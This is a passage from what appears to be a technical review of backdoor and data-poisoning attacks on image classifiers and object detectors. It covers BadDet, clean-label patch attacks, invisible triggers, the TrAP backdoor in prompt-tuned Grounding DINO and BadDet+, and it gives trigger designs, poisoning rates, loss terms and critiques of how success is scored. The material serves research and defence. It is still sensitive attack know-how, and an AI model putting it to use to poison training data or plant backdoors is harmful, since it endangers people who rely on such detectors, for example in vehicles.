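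Later attacks hide the trigger in other ways. WaNet bends the image slightly, BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels, and ISSBA hides a different pattern in each image. They don't all assume the same attacker. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) classes WaNet and BppAttack as attacks that need control of the training process.

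*3S-Attack* is a recent attempt to work without that control. The attacker trains their own model on clean data and uses Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that drive a classification, on a picture of the target class. A mathematical transform splits that picture into frequencies, from broad shading to fine detail. The frequencies that hardly change when the unimportant parts are masked become the trigger. The attacker shifts the same frequencies in other images towards those values, limits the change to each pixel, and relabels the images as the target class. In the victim's training data, a small set of frequency values then recurs under one label. A picture of the target class already has these values, which should make the poisoned images look more ordinary to the network too.

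Yin and colleagues report an attack success rate for *3S-Attack* of 89.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and between 92.4% and 97.4% on four other datasets. WaNet scored higher on four of the five datasets, but *3S-Attack* changes the picture less. On CIFAR-10, its distortion score corresponds to a typical change of about 4 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, compared with about 8 for WaNet.

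These results are weaker evidence than they look. Yin and colleagues don't report poisoning rates or clean accuracies for them, so a reader can't tell whether each attack used the same amount of poison or how much it reduced the model's accuracy on clean images. The distortion score also compares each poisoned image with its original. Wang and colleagues point out in their paper on visible triggers that nobody inspecting a dataset has the original. Yin and colleagues also found that one existing defence consistently detects their attack.

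### Getting past a check of the labels

A picture of a cat labeled "truck" is obviously mislabeled, even if the attacker hides the trigger well. Clean-label poisoning avoids this problem by putting the trigger in correctly labeled images, such as trucks labeled "truck", but the network can then learn to recognize the truck and ignore the trigger.

The remedy of first making the images harder to classify goes back to *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019). The paper did this with either small adversarial changes to the pixels or a generative model that produces less typical examples. A person can still recognize the object in the resulting images, such as a truck.

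The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a hidden-trigger backdoor attack, in which the attacker slightly alters ordinary images of the target class until their features resemble those of triggered images. Someone inspecting the altered images sees no wrong labels or triggers, but the attacker needs some model to compute the features.

Recent re-tests show that older clean-label methods need a lot of poison. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, poisoning 10% of the target class gave an ASR of 48.18% for the SIG attack and only 1.78% for CL. The experimenters had to poison half of the target class to get attacks worth defending against. In a dataset with ten equal classes, that is 5% of all images. In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred equal classes, the whole target class is only 1% of the data, so a clean-label attacker cannot poison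 more than 1% of the images.

*Narcissus* (2022) reports an attack that needs far fewer poisoned images. It poisons 0.5% of the target class, or 0.05% of the training set (25 images in a set of 50,000). The trained classifier then labels triggered images from any class as the target class, while keeping good accuracy on clean images. The attacker needs only representative examples of the target class, whereas earlier clean-label attacks relied on knowing the entire training set. If this result holds up, the high poisoning rates in the re-tests reflect the particular methods tested and are not a lower limit for clean-label poisoning in general.

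### Poisoning only the labels

A hired annotator cannot change the images, so the attack in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* relies on corner pixels that already score highly in some images. A network can learn the scoring rule because it has almost the same form as one of the network's filters, a weighted sum over a small square followed by a threshold.

The experiments used false labels for 5% of the images, or 2,500 in CIFAR-10. Success rates are reported separately for test images that happen to have the feature and for images that the attacker edits to have it.

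| Dataset and network | ASR, natural images | ASR, edited images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 61.1% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (ResNet20) | 89.9% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10, transformer (SimpleViT) | 62.7% | 39.1% |

An attacker can produce edited images on demand, unlike natural ones, but on CIFAR-10 fewer than half of the edited images set off the backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 2%, most edited images failed, although natural images still often triggered it. Clean accuracy fell slightly as the poisoning rate rose. Choosing the pixel weights by optimisation instead of at random made edited images trigger the backdoor more often and natural images less often.

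The paper also acknowledges that more complicated data augmentation could severely disrupt the attack. Augmentation randomly crops, masks or otherwise varies images during training, which can easily remove or move a few corner pixels. Many companies already augment their images, so this is a serious weakness. Label-only poisoning requires the least access of these attacks but, on this evidence, gives the attacker the least reliable control.

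### Many attacks under one set of conditions

Success rates are hard to compare across attack papers because most use their own datasets, networks and poisoning rates. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* with 180 training runs, covering four triggers, three networks and every possible target class in two datasets. They replaced 10% of the target class with poisoned images, which was about 2% of all images in the flower dataset.

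Attack success rates varied widely, with several combinations of trigger and network exceeding 60%, well below the rates of over 90% common in attack papers. The smallest network, NasNet-Mobile, was by far the hardest to backdoor on the flower photographs. The choice of trigger greatly affected the attack success rate but barely changed the model's accuracy, so accuracy did not indicate how strong the backdoor was. A few rounds of further training on clean data made the backdoors largely ineffective.

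*BackdoorBench* (2024) is the largest comparison of this kind. It covers 11,492 pairings of an attack and a defence across five poisoning rates, four networks and four datasets. Its stated motivation is that differences in set-up had made comparisons unfair and sometimes led to false conclusions.

Papers define even the attack success rate (ASR) differently. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025), which attacks classifiers built on a large model that links images to text, defines ASR as the rate of incorrect predictions on poisoned data. Taken literally, that counts any wrong class as a success, whereas the usual definition counts only the target class. The paper also gives its attacker full access to data and training and calls this the standard assumption, while Yin and colleagues describe a data-only attacker as the common assumption.

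The choice of poisoning rate can distort results in either direction. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) lowers the rate for each attack until the attack success rate is only around 90%. This is closer to what a careful attacker would do, and it makes the backdoors considerably harder to detect than those in the original defence papers, which used much higher poisoning rates.

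Simple attacks on simple data remain very effective. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found an ASR between 96.7% and 100% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, at poisoning rates of up to 20%. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.3 points. None of its classifiers were deep networks. One was logistic regression, which gives each pixel a single weight per class, and with 5% poison on MNIST it reached an ASR of 98.6% with no loss of accuracy. A model with almost no spare capacity can therefore learn a trigger that is easy enough, so the great capacity of deep networks, which the survey by Li and colleagues blames for backdoors, can't be the whole explanation.

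### From small pictures to a camera's view

All of these scores depend only on which class the classifier outputs for each image. The images are also prepared for this task. The German traffic-sign set that Yin and colleagues use consists of signs already cropped from photographs, so the classifier never has to find one. A detector or a grasping arm gets the whole scene. A trigger 3 pixels wide spans about 9% of the width of a CIFAR-10 image. If the same trigger spanned 9% of the width of a stop sign that is 60 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel-wide camera frame, it would be less than 6 pixels across, and the network would first have to locate the sign.

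In nearly every experiment, a program also inserts the trigger into the test images, often with exactly the same position, size and colours as in training. Gu and colleagues photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it, and their network labelled it "speed limit" with 95% confidence, but a success rate can't be calculated from one photograph. Chen and colleagues photographed people wearing real glasses and found that the attacker had to include real photographs among the poisoned images, not just digitally edited ones.

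The datasets are also small. *3S-Attack* uses five, each with about 24,000 to 60,000 training images, and the images in four of them are no larger than 32 by 32 pixels. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* attacks much larger networks but still tests them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. These results don't show whether an attacker would need to poison the same percentage of a training set of a hundred million images, which could be a million images, or only the same number, which could be a few hundred.

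## Dataset experiments on object detectors

In *BadDet*, Chan and colleagues tested whether a trigger can make a detector miss an object or report one that isn't there, which the road-sign experiment in *BadNets* had not tested. *BadDet* defines four goals for an attacker. In object generation, the trigger makes the detector report an object where there is none. In regional misclassification, a trigger on an object changes the class the detector assigns to it. In global misclassification, a single trigger changes the class assigned to every object in the image. In object disappearance, a trigger on an object makes the detector miss it.

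Researchers still use most of this list. *ODPure* (2026), which proposes a defence, lists generation, misclassification and disappearance as the attacks on detectors. *DETOUR* (2026) splits each into a targeted version, aimed at one class, and an untargeted one. Its untargeted disappearance attack, for example, makes the detector miss every object in the picture. According to *CIS-BA* (2025), the usual design still pairs one trigger with one object, although some newer attacks use combinations of objects.

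### One picture, four false annotations

Take a training picture 640 pixels wide and 480 pixels high that shows a person and two cars. Its annotation lists three boxes, each with a class, a top-left corner and a bottom-right corner:

- person, from (80, 200) to (140, 380)
- car, from (220, 240) to (380, 340)
- car, from (420, 230) to (600, 350)

The attacker's target class is "person", as in the main experiments by Chan and colleagues. The table shows what the attacker does to this picture for each goal.

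| Goal | Where the trigger goes | Annotation after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Object generation | A random place, here centred on (300, 100) | The three original boxes, plus "person" from (285, 70) to (315, 130) |
| Regional misclassification | The top-left corner of each car's box | The same three boxes, all with the class "person" |
| Global misclassification | The top-left corner of the picture | The same three boxes, all with the class "person" |
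| Object disappearance | The top-left corner of the person's box | The two cars only |

For object generation, the attacker draws a 30-by-60-pixel box around the trigger, roughly the shape of a standing person. The true boxes are unchanged, so the detector learns to add a person while still detecting the real objects.

The two misclassification attacks change the annotation in the same way and differ only in the trigger. When each car has a trigger on it, the network can learn a local rule, because everything it needs is inside the car's box. If the only trigger is in the corner of the picture, the network's classification of a car has to depend on a pattern at (0, 0), several hundred pixels away.

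The goals also differ in which pictures an attacker can use. An attacker can add a false person to any picture, but a disappearance attack on people needs pictures that contain people, and a misclassification attack needs pictures that contain objects other than people.

### Results on VOC and COCO

Chan and colleagues poisoned two standard datasets, PASCAL VOC (20 classes) and COCO (80 classes), and trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on each. Faster R-CNN proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies them, while YOLOv3 predicts all boxes in a single pass. The trigger was a small chessboard pattern that they blended into the image at half strength.

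In these experiments, a generation attack counts as successful if the detector reports a "person" at the trigger with a confidence above 0.5 and an IoU above 0.5 with the planned box. For misclassification, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of objects from other classes that the detector reports as "person". For disappearance, it is the share of people whose box vanishes or falls below a confidence of 0.5.

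| Goal | Poisoning rate | Trigger, pixels | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | 10% | 9 × 9 | 98.1% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Regional misclassification | 30% | 29 × 29 | 88.2% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 59.4% |
| Global misclassification | 30% | 49 × 49 | 61.5% | 47.4% | 75.7% | 48.5% |
| Object disappearance | 20% | 29 × 29 | 67.3% | 80.0% | 55.3% | 57.4% |

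Generation worked almost every time, and the false detections of people had an average confidence above 0.95. Global misclassification scored lower than regional misclassification in three of the four columns and the same in the fourth, even though its trigger was larger. Both did worse on COCO. Chan and colleagues explain that COCO contains many small objects that the detector misses with or without a trigger, and that these lower the ASR because they still count in the total.

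The misclassification figures can overstate how well the attack works. A detector can report two boxes for one car, one labelled "person" and one labelled "car", and the attack success rate (ASR) still counts this as a success. Dunnett and colleagues later measured this problem.

Chan and colleagues report that the backdoored detectors lost less than 10% of their performance on clean images. The misclassification attacks reduced clean performance more than the generation attack did. Faster R-CNN on VOC had a clean mAP of 69.6% with the generation backdoor, 67.2% with regional misclassification and 66.4% with global misclassification. The misclassification attacks also used higher poisoning rates, which may explain the difference.

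As the earlier example with twenty classes suggested, mAP barely drops when a disappearance attack targets one class. Faster R-CNN's average precision for "person", scored against the true boxes, fell from 56.8% on clean COCO images to 11.2% on triggered ones. Its mAP over all 80 classes fell only from 36.9% to 36.1%.

The trigger's appearance mattered little. A watermelon, a sun and a Pokéball worked about as well as the chessboard. For every goal except disappearance, Chan and colleagues could blend the trigger in at a strength of 0.1, which made it almost invisible. Placing it at random also made little difference, with an ASR of 88.3% for regional misclassification and 67.8% for disappearance on VOC. In that test, however, the training images also had randomly placed triggers, so the detector had learned to respond to them anywhere in the box.

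### Why creating an object is easier than cancelling one

The generation attack outperformed the disappearance attack in every column of the table, with half the poisoning rate and a trigger a tenth of the size. Chan and colleagues attribute this to what the network has to learn. It can generate a person just by recognising the trigger, which always looks the same. To make a person disappear, it must also use the trigger to offset the features of someone who is still visible. The same small pattern has to work whether people are standing, sitting, turned away or partly hidden behind cars.

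The way detectors produce boxes also makes disappearance attacks harder than generation attacks. A detector considers many overlapping candidate boxes for each object. A generation attack needs only one candidate at the trigger to get a high confidence, but a disappearance attack has to lower the confidence of every good candidate on the person.

When Chan and colleagues tested the small trigger on detectors without the backdoor, fewer than 5% of the people carrying it disappeared, so the trigger does not simply cover the person up. In detectors with the backdoor, the boxes that vanished had an average confidence below 0.22, compared with more than 0.75 for people without a trigger.

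Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring. The total for disappearance includes every annotated person, even those the detector would have missed without an attack. An honest detector on COCO surely misses more than 5% of the people, so the low score for honest detectors suggests that these misses don't count as successes. If so, even a perfect disappearance attack would score below 100%, a limit that doesn't apply to generation attacks.

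Disappearance is even harder with a rare target class. When the target class on VOC was "sheep" instead of "person", the ASR for generation was 98.7%, but the ASR for disappearance fell from 67.3% to 37.2%. Chan and colleagues conclude that disappearance needs more examples of the target class. Their poisoning rate for disappearance also dropped from 20% to 1%, so the attacker had much less poisoned data as well as a different class. In practice, a rare class limits the poisoning rate, because an attacker can't delete more sheep labels than the dataset contains.

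### Fine-tuning on clean images from another dataset

Chan and colleagues trained both detectors on poisoned COCO images, then fine-tuned them on clean VOC images to test whether a backdoor in a pretrained detector survives the user's fine-tuning.

| Goal | Faster R-CNN before | After | YOLOv3 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | 95.4% | 93.8% | 95.8% | 92.1% |
| Regional misclassification | 62.8% | 18.1% | 59.4% | 17.6% |
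| Global misclassification | 47.4% | 13.9% | 48.5% | 14.5% |
| Object disappearance | 80.0% | 63.0% | 57.4% | 50.9% |

The success rate of the generation attack hardly changed, and the disappearance attack kept most of its success rate, but both kinds of misclassification attack lost about 70% of theirs. The later figures come from VOC test images and the earlier ones from COCO. This difference can't explain the drop, because misclassification had worked better on VOC than on COCO in the main experiment.

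Chan and colleagues explain that the generation attack survives fine-tuning because the network only has to recognize the trigger, whatever else is in the picture, and training on clean images does not teach it to stop. For disappearance, the trigger cancels the features of a person, and people look much the same in both datasets. Misclassification depends on both the trigger and the features of the object underneath, and those features can change when the new dataset defines a class differently. In VOC, "tv" includes computer monitors and laptops, while COCO has a separate class for laptops and uses "tv" only for television sets. After fine-tuning, the trigger caused the detector to label 5% of "tv" objects as people, compared with 38% of cars.

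Those two classes fit the explanation but don't prove it, because they also differ in other ways, such as size and how often they appear. The detector would mistake more than a third of the triggered cars for people, so the average ASR of about 18% could falsely reassure the maker of a driverless vehicle.

Chan and colleagues write in their abstract that fine-tuning cannot remove the backdoor, but their results support this only for the generation and disappearance attacks. Retraining on Swedish signs similarly weakened the *BadNets* backdoor.

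### Making any object disappear

The disappearance attack in *BadDet* works on one class, which the attacker has to choose before training. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) removes this restriction. The attacker again controls only the data, but picks objects of any class at random, puts a white patch in the middle of each, and sets the width and height of the object's box to zero. If the attacker chose the first car in the picture with the person and two cars, the car's annotation would keep the class "car" and the centre (300, 290), but the box would have no area. The patch covers 1% of the original box, and the poisoning rate is 5%.

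Luo and colleagues tested three detectors on COCO and put a patch on every object in the triggered test images. They report COCO's version of mAP, which averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and so gives lower numbers than mAP at a threshold of 0.5 alone.

| Detector | Honest, no trigger | Honest, trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4% | 35.2% | 36.9% | 10.6% |
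| Sparse R-CNN | 40.0% | 35.7% | 39.0% | 7.7% |
| TOOD | 41.7% | 39.2% | 41.1% | 13.5% |

The patch alone lowered mAP by 2 to 4 points in a detector without the backdoor, and the backdoor reduced mAP by about 25 more. This attack affects every class, so averaging over classes doesn't hide the effect the way it did in *BadDet*. But mAP also falls when a detector misplaces a box or draws two around one object, so the table doesn't show how many objects went undetected. Dunnett and colleagues later counted them one by one.

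Raising the poisoning rate made the attack stronger and the detector worse on clean images. Three other patch designs gave results similar to the white patch's. Fine-tuning on clean images from the same benchmark left Faster R-CNN's mAP on triggered images below 15%. Luo and colleagues also stuck a printed patch on a pair of scissors and a mobile phone and filmed them with an iPhone. They show pictures in which the detector misses both objects, but give no success rate.

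They consider the attack hard to notice because human annotators often forget a box, especially in crowded pictures. This is fair for boxes that are missing altogether. But if the poisoned objects have boxes with zero width and height, a simple script that looks for boxes without area would find every one of them in the dataset.

### Poisoning images without touching the boxes

An attacker can poison a detector's training data without using false bounding boxes. *Attacking by Aligning* (Cheng, Hu and Cheng, 2023) describes a clean-label attack that does this for both object disappearance and object generation.

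The disappearance attack exploits the way detectors learn about background. YOLO models divide the picture into a grid and consider several candidate boxes in each cell. Every candidate $j$ in cell $i$ has a confidence $C_{ij}$. Where the annotation contains no object, training pushes this confidence towards zero by adding the penalty

$$L_{\text{noobj}}=\lambda_{\text{noobj}}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{background}}\big(C_{ij}-0\big)^2,$$

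where $\lambda_{\text{noobj}}$ sets how much errors on background count. The attacker scatters small patches of noise over the background, outside all the boxes. In the example picture, five patches might go on the road and the sky, while the person and both cars keep their correct annotations. The network learns that a region with this patch is background. At test time the attacker puts the patch on a car, the confidence there drops, and the car's box disappears. Faster R-CNN has a separate stage that selects regions worth classifying, and the patch teaches that stage to pass over the region.

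In a generation attack, the attacker puts the patch in the middle of every object of the target class. Cheng and colleagues chose hair dryers, which appear in only about 190 (0.16%) of COCO's training images. The network learns to associate the patch with hair dryers and reports one wherever the patch appears.

Clean-label poisoning was hard in classifiers because the attacker could use only images of the target class. In a disappearance attack on a detector, the background acts as the target class, and nearly every photograph has plenty of it, so the attacker has ample correctly annotated material. The generation attack, however, faces the same limit as the classifier attack. Its poisoning rate of 0.16% means altering every hair dryer in the dataset.

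| Detector | Poisoning rate for disappearance | Disappearance ASR | Generation ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10% | 93.5% | 99.1% |
| YOLOv8 | 10% | 85.9% | 96.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 77.0% | 91.9% |
| DETR | 100% | 50.7% | 94.2% |

Honest detectors lost at most 6.6% of patched objects and almost never reported a hair dryer at the patch. The backdoored detectors' mAP on clean images was within about one point of the honest detectors' mAP.

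The best-known result from this paper is an ASR of more than 92% for disappearance attacks on YOLOv3 at a poisoning rate of 5%. The ASR was 43.9% at a rate of 1% and barely changed between 5% and 50%. With five patches in each poisoned image, a 5% rate on COCO means nearly 30,000 patches. For Faster R-CNN and DETR, a transformer-based detector, Cheng and colleagues poisoned every training image. An attacker would therefore have to supply the whole dataset, and anyone who opened a few of its images would see the same patches of noise in all of them. Even with every image poisoned, DETR detected about half of the triggered objects.

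These scores also come from an easier test than the one in *BadDet*. Cheng and colleagues put the trigger only on objects that the backdoored detector finds correctly without it, and only on objects at least five times as wide and as high as the trigger, so with a trigger of 30 by 30 pixels, each test object is at least 150 pixels wide and high. These rules sensibly exclude objects that the detector would have missed anyway or that the patch would cover, but they also exclude the small objects that lowered the COCO scores in *BadDet*. The scores of 92.6% here and 57.4% in *BadDet* therefore don't show that one attack is better.

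On all four detectors, generation again scored higher than disappearance. During training, however, YOLOv3 learned the disappearance attack faster, reaching a very high ASR after one pass through the data. Cheng and colleagues suspect that a patch of noise is easy to associate with background because much background consists of simple textures, such as brick, sky or calm water, whereas a hair dryer has more abstract features. The two findings are compatible, because a network may quickly learn to associate the patch with background and still sometimes detect a clearly visible object.

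The backdoored YOLOv3 model also kept an ASR of 97.5% for disappearance and 91.2% for generation on BDD100K, a dataset of driving scenes, without further training. After fine-tuning on about 21,000 clean images from VOC and COCO, the ASR stayed near 100% for generation and above 90% for disappearance, which agrees with the pattern in *BadDet*. One detector could hold both backdoors at once when each used a different patch.

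### Triggers that people cannot see

*Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (Shin, 2024) replaces visible triggers, such as a chessboard or a patch of noise, with a very faint change to the pixels inside a box. A second network, the generator, computes this change separately for each image, and a mask confines it to the box. The change is limited to 0.02 for Faster R-CNN and 0.01 for YOLOv3 and YOLOv5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, these limits are about 5 and 3 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

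Shin assumes an attacker who controls the whole training process and delivers the finished model, which is far more access than the attacks on data require. The attacker trains the detector and the generator together, so the detector learns to respond to the faint change while the generator learns which change works best. The attacker starts training with a limit of 0.05 and then lowers it. Once the generator has settled, the attacker freezes it and continues to train the detector.

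Overlapping objects cause a problem that classifiers don't have. Suppose the person in the example picture stands in front of a car, and the attacker wants only the person to disappear. The trigger fills the person's box, so part of it also lies in the car's box. The detector would have to ignore one box containing the trigger and keep another. Shin avoids this contradiction by also poisoning every box that overlaps the first, then every box that overlaps those, and so on.

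| Goal | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object disappearance | 98.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Misclassification | 95.0% | 96.5% | 96.2% |
| Object generation | 87.1% | 95.2% | 93.4% |

These results are for VOC, where clean mAP fell by at most 1.2 points. Disappearance attacks worked best and generation attacks worst, the reverse of the order in *BadDet*. The design of the trigger probably explains much of this difference. In a disappearance attack, the faint change covers the whole object and can alter all its features, whereas a small patch has to outweigh them. In a generation attack, the trigger region has a random size and shape, and the detector has to draw a box that matches this barely visible region with an IoU above 0.5. In *BadDet*, every false person had the same size.

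The scoring also slightly favours Shin. It counts disappearance and misclassification only for objects that the detector finds without the trigger, as in the test by Cheng and colleagues. For misclassification, the stated rule requires only that the trigger change the object's class, while *BadDet* requires the new class to be the one the attacker chose.

At test time, the attacker must run the generator on each image and edit the result before it reaches the detector. A printed trigger seems unlikely to work, because the change is smaller than the noise and lighting differences in ordinary photographs. An attacker who can edit images between the camera and the detector could also erase the person from them, so the invisible trigger helps only if someone else is watching the same images.

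### A backdoor in the learned prompts

All of these detectors detect only a fixed list of classes. An open-vocabulary detector takes an image and a list of words, such as "cat, dog, horse", and finds the objects they describe. It compares the features of each image region with those of each word, and their similarity determines the confidence. Grounding DINO and GLIP, two well-known examples, were trained on very large collections of images and text, which an attacker would struggle to poison.

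Raj and Arora (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, attack a later step. A company with a few hundred annotated pictures might pay an outside firm to adapt Grounding DINO to them by prompt tuning. Prompt tuning leaves the detector's weights unchanged and trains about 0.2 million additional numbers, called prompts, which the software inserts alongside the image features and the words. These prompts are not readable text. The forms of ordinary fine-tuning in the same tests train 21 to 36 million numbers.

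In the TrAP attack, the dishonest firm trains the prompts on clean and triggered images with equal weight and optimises the trigger's pattern at the same time. The trigger is a patch in the middle of the object. It starts at 20% of the width and height of the object's box, because a network learns a large patch more easily, and shrinks to 10% for the last third of the training. The company gets back a working detector with its original weights unchanged, so comparing those weights with the public version would not reveal the attack.

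Raj and Arora tested TrAP on six small datasets. The table gives the ASR for misclassification and, for disappearance, the average precision of the target class with and without the trigger. The dataset sizes come from the appendix to the paper's 2025 preprint.

| Dataset | Training images | Misclassification ASR | Target class, no trigger | Target class, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 878 | 79% | 83.5% | 6.8% |
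| Aquarium | 448 | 88% | 51.4% | 3.6% |
| Shellfish | 406 | 75% | 58.4% | 6.9% |
| Thermal | 142 | 92% | 63.9% | 24.6% |
| Aerial Drone | 52 | 83% | 39.8% | 35.2% |
| Mushrooms | 41 | 100% | 80.4% | 26.3% |

The table omits the ASR for disappearance, which was 100% on five of the datasets and 90% on the sixth, because it is weak evidence that the trigger works. A rival method that trained only the text prompts also scored 100% on Vehicles, although the average precision for buses was 78.57% both with and without the trigger. Raj and Arora warn that a model can reach a high ASR by suppressing the target class whether or not the trigger is present. The unchanged average precision suggests a more specific cause. Average precision depends on how the boxes rank by confidence, while the ASR counts only boxes with a confidence above 0.5. A model that finds every bus with a confidence of 0.4 can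 therefore have both a high average precision and an ASR of 100%.

The smallest datasets give the weakest evidence. On Aerial Drone, the trigger lowered the average precision for cars by less than five points, so the disappearance attack failed. On Mushrooms, the misclassification ASR of 100% was measured on five validation images. In one of these images, the detector misidentifies a mushroom's species even without the trigger, which the preprint attributes to overfitting.

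On all six datasets, the backdoored detector did better on clean images than unadapted Grounding DINO, so the company would see the improvement it had paid for. Honest prompt tuning is a fairer comparison. On Vehicles, honestly tuning the text prompts alone gave a clean mAP of 66.8%, compared with 64.9% for TrAP. The company could notice this difference only if it also had an honestly tuned version.

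The backdoor seems to depend mostly on the image prompts. On Vehicles, training only the text prompts gave a misclassification ASR of 8%, training only the image prompts gave 64%, and training both gave 79%. The preprint also reports an ASR of 94.4% on Vehicles for a generation attack that makes the model detect a nonexistent bus in a box of fixed size.

The attack's success still depends on the class name given to the detector at inference. Raj and Arora trained the misclassification attack with the class name "bus" and then tested other wordings. The ASR fell from 79% to 71% with "buses", 49% with "omnibus" and 4% with "a bus", while clean mAP dropped by no more than two points. They suspect that the prompts had overfitted to the exact word, and expect that an attacker could prevent this by training on several phrasings.

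## Re-tests with moved, resized and physical triggers

The misclassification scores in *BadDet* count an attack as successful even when the detector also reports the object's real class. Dunnett and colleagues re-tested the BadDet attack and several others using stricter measures, triggers scaled to the object's size, and photographs of real road signs carrying a physical trigger. They then designed an attack, BadDet+, to correct the weaknesses they found.

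Their trigger is a blue square with sides a tenth as long as the object's shorter side, but no less than 4 pixels and no more than 24. In each test they put it on one object, whereas Luo and colleagues put a patch on every object in the picture. They tested Faster R-CNN, FCOS (which, like YOLO, predicts all boxes in one pass) and DINO (a transformer-based detector) on COCO.

### A false class beside the true one

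To measure how often this happens, Dunnett and colleagues add the true detection rate (TDR), the share of triggered objects that the detector still reports under their real class. An attacker who wants to replace the real class needs a high attack success rate (ASR) and a low TDR.

| Detector | BadDet ASR | BadDet TDR | BadDet+ ASR | BadDet+ TDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99.5% | 75.9% | 99.3% | 2.8% |
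| Faster R-CNN | 99.5% | 44.7% | 99.5% | 3.2% |
| DINO | 99.3% | 58.3% | 97.3% | 1.5% |

Out of 100 triggered objects, FCOS with the BadDet backdoor reported the false class for about 99 and the real class for about 76, so for at least 75 objects the attack added a false label without removing the real one. The harm depends on the software that uses the boxes. A car that brakes for both people and cars would brake whichever label it used, but one that receives "stop" and "speed limit" for the same sign has to choose between them.

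### Counting the objects that disappear

Luo and colleagues judged their disappearance attack by how far mAP fell on triggered images, but duplicate or misplaced boxes also lower mAP. Dunnett and colleagues measured both mAP and the share of objects that vanished from the detector's output.

| Detector | mAP on triggered images | Triggered objects that vanished |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 4.9% | 28.7% |
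| Faster R-CNN | 3.8% | 44.4% |
| DINO | 0.2% | 97.9% |

On FCOS, more than 70% of the objects were still detected even though the mAP was close to zero. The backdoored detectors often drew duplicate boxes, or "phantom" boxes next to the object. Dunnett and colleagues suspect that these come from the boxes of zero width and height in the poisoned annotations. Deleting the zero-size boxes from the annotations hardly changed the share of objects that vanished, which was 35.1% on FCOS, 39.7% on Faster R-CNN and 97.4% on DINO.

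They make the same criticism of *BadDet*, where it is less deserved, because Chan and colleagues also counted the people who vanished.

The clean-label attack by Cheng and colleagues trains the detector to treat a patch of noise as background, but the patch is the same size in every training and test image. A sticker on a real car looks larger as the car approaches. The table gives the disappearance ASR for a patch of fixed size and for one that scales with the object.

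| Detector | Trained on one size, same size in test | Trained on one size, scaled in test | Trained on random sizes, scaled in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 61.8% | 38.2% | 61.9% |
| FCOS | 56.0% | 33.4% | 55.2% |
| DINO | 50.7% | 32.2% | 79.9% |

The trigger's size explains only part of the gap between these scores of 32% to 38% and the attack's best-known result of 92%. The 92% came from YOLOv3, which the COCO re-test did not include, and from a test on large objects that the detector had already found. For Faster R-CNN, Cheng and colleagues reported 77.0%. The re-test gave only 61.8% with a fixed patch, and scaling the patch lowered the score by a further 24 points.

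An attacker who controls only the images can fix this weakness by scattering patches of different sizes in them. On DINO, however, this lowered clean mAP to 38.5%, compared with 50.4% for the model without a backdoor, a loss that a buyer could easily notice.

The attack success rate (ASR) in these tests counts every triggered object whose real class the detector fails to report, including objects that a detector without a backdoor would also have missed. Some of the remaining 32% to 38% may therefore be unrelated to the trigger.

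Dunnett and colleagues also write that all earlier attacks were tested with a single trigger position, although Chan and colleagues had tried random placements. Position does matter for some attacks. On the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, a collection of street photographs with annotated signs, deleting the boxes of triggered signs gave a disappearance ASR of 65.1% on YOLOv5 with a fixed trigger position, but 17.3% when triggers were placed randomly in both the training and test images. The ASR of BadDet+ fell only from 93.0% to 87.1%.

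### Disappearance as misclassification into the background

For each candidate box, a detector computes a score for every class. Many detectors also compute a score for "background", and the others treat a box as background if all its class scores are low. Software discards background boxes, so a disappearance attack can be seen as a misclassification attack whose target class is background. Both attacks first have to suppress the score of the object's real class.

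BadDet+ does this with an extra term in the training loss. Let $i$ be an object that carries the trigger and $y_i$ its real class. Let $j$ be a predicted box whose IoU with the object's true box exceeds a threshold, and $z_{j,y_i}$ the score that the detector gives box $j$ for class $y_i$. The penalty is

$$P=\sum_{(i,j)}-\log\big[1-\sigma(z_{j,y_i}-\tau)\big],\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

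where $\tau$ sets the score above which the penalty becomes large. The attacker adds $\lambda P$ to the detector's ordinary loss, with $\lambda$ as the weight of the penalty.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0 and a predicted box around a triggered car has a score of 4 for "car", a confidence of 98%. The box adds 4.02 to the penalty. At a confidence of 50% it would add 0.69, and at 2% only 0.02. Training can reduce the penalty only by lowering the confidence in "car", and the penalty has little effect once that confidence is low. The ordinary loss then trains the detector to report the target class if the attacker relabelled the car, or background if the attacker deleted its box. For detectors such as Faster R-CNN, whose class probabilities must sum to 1, the penalty uses the real class's score relative to all the others.

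The sum covers every predicted box that closely overlaps the object, and an object without a trigger adds nothing to it. Dunnett and colleagues show mathematically that clean predictions should therefore stay almost the same if the detector's last layer is linear and the trigger's features are unrelated to ordinary ones.

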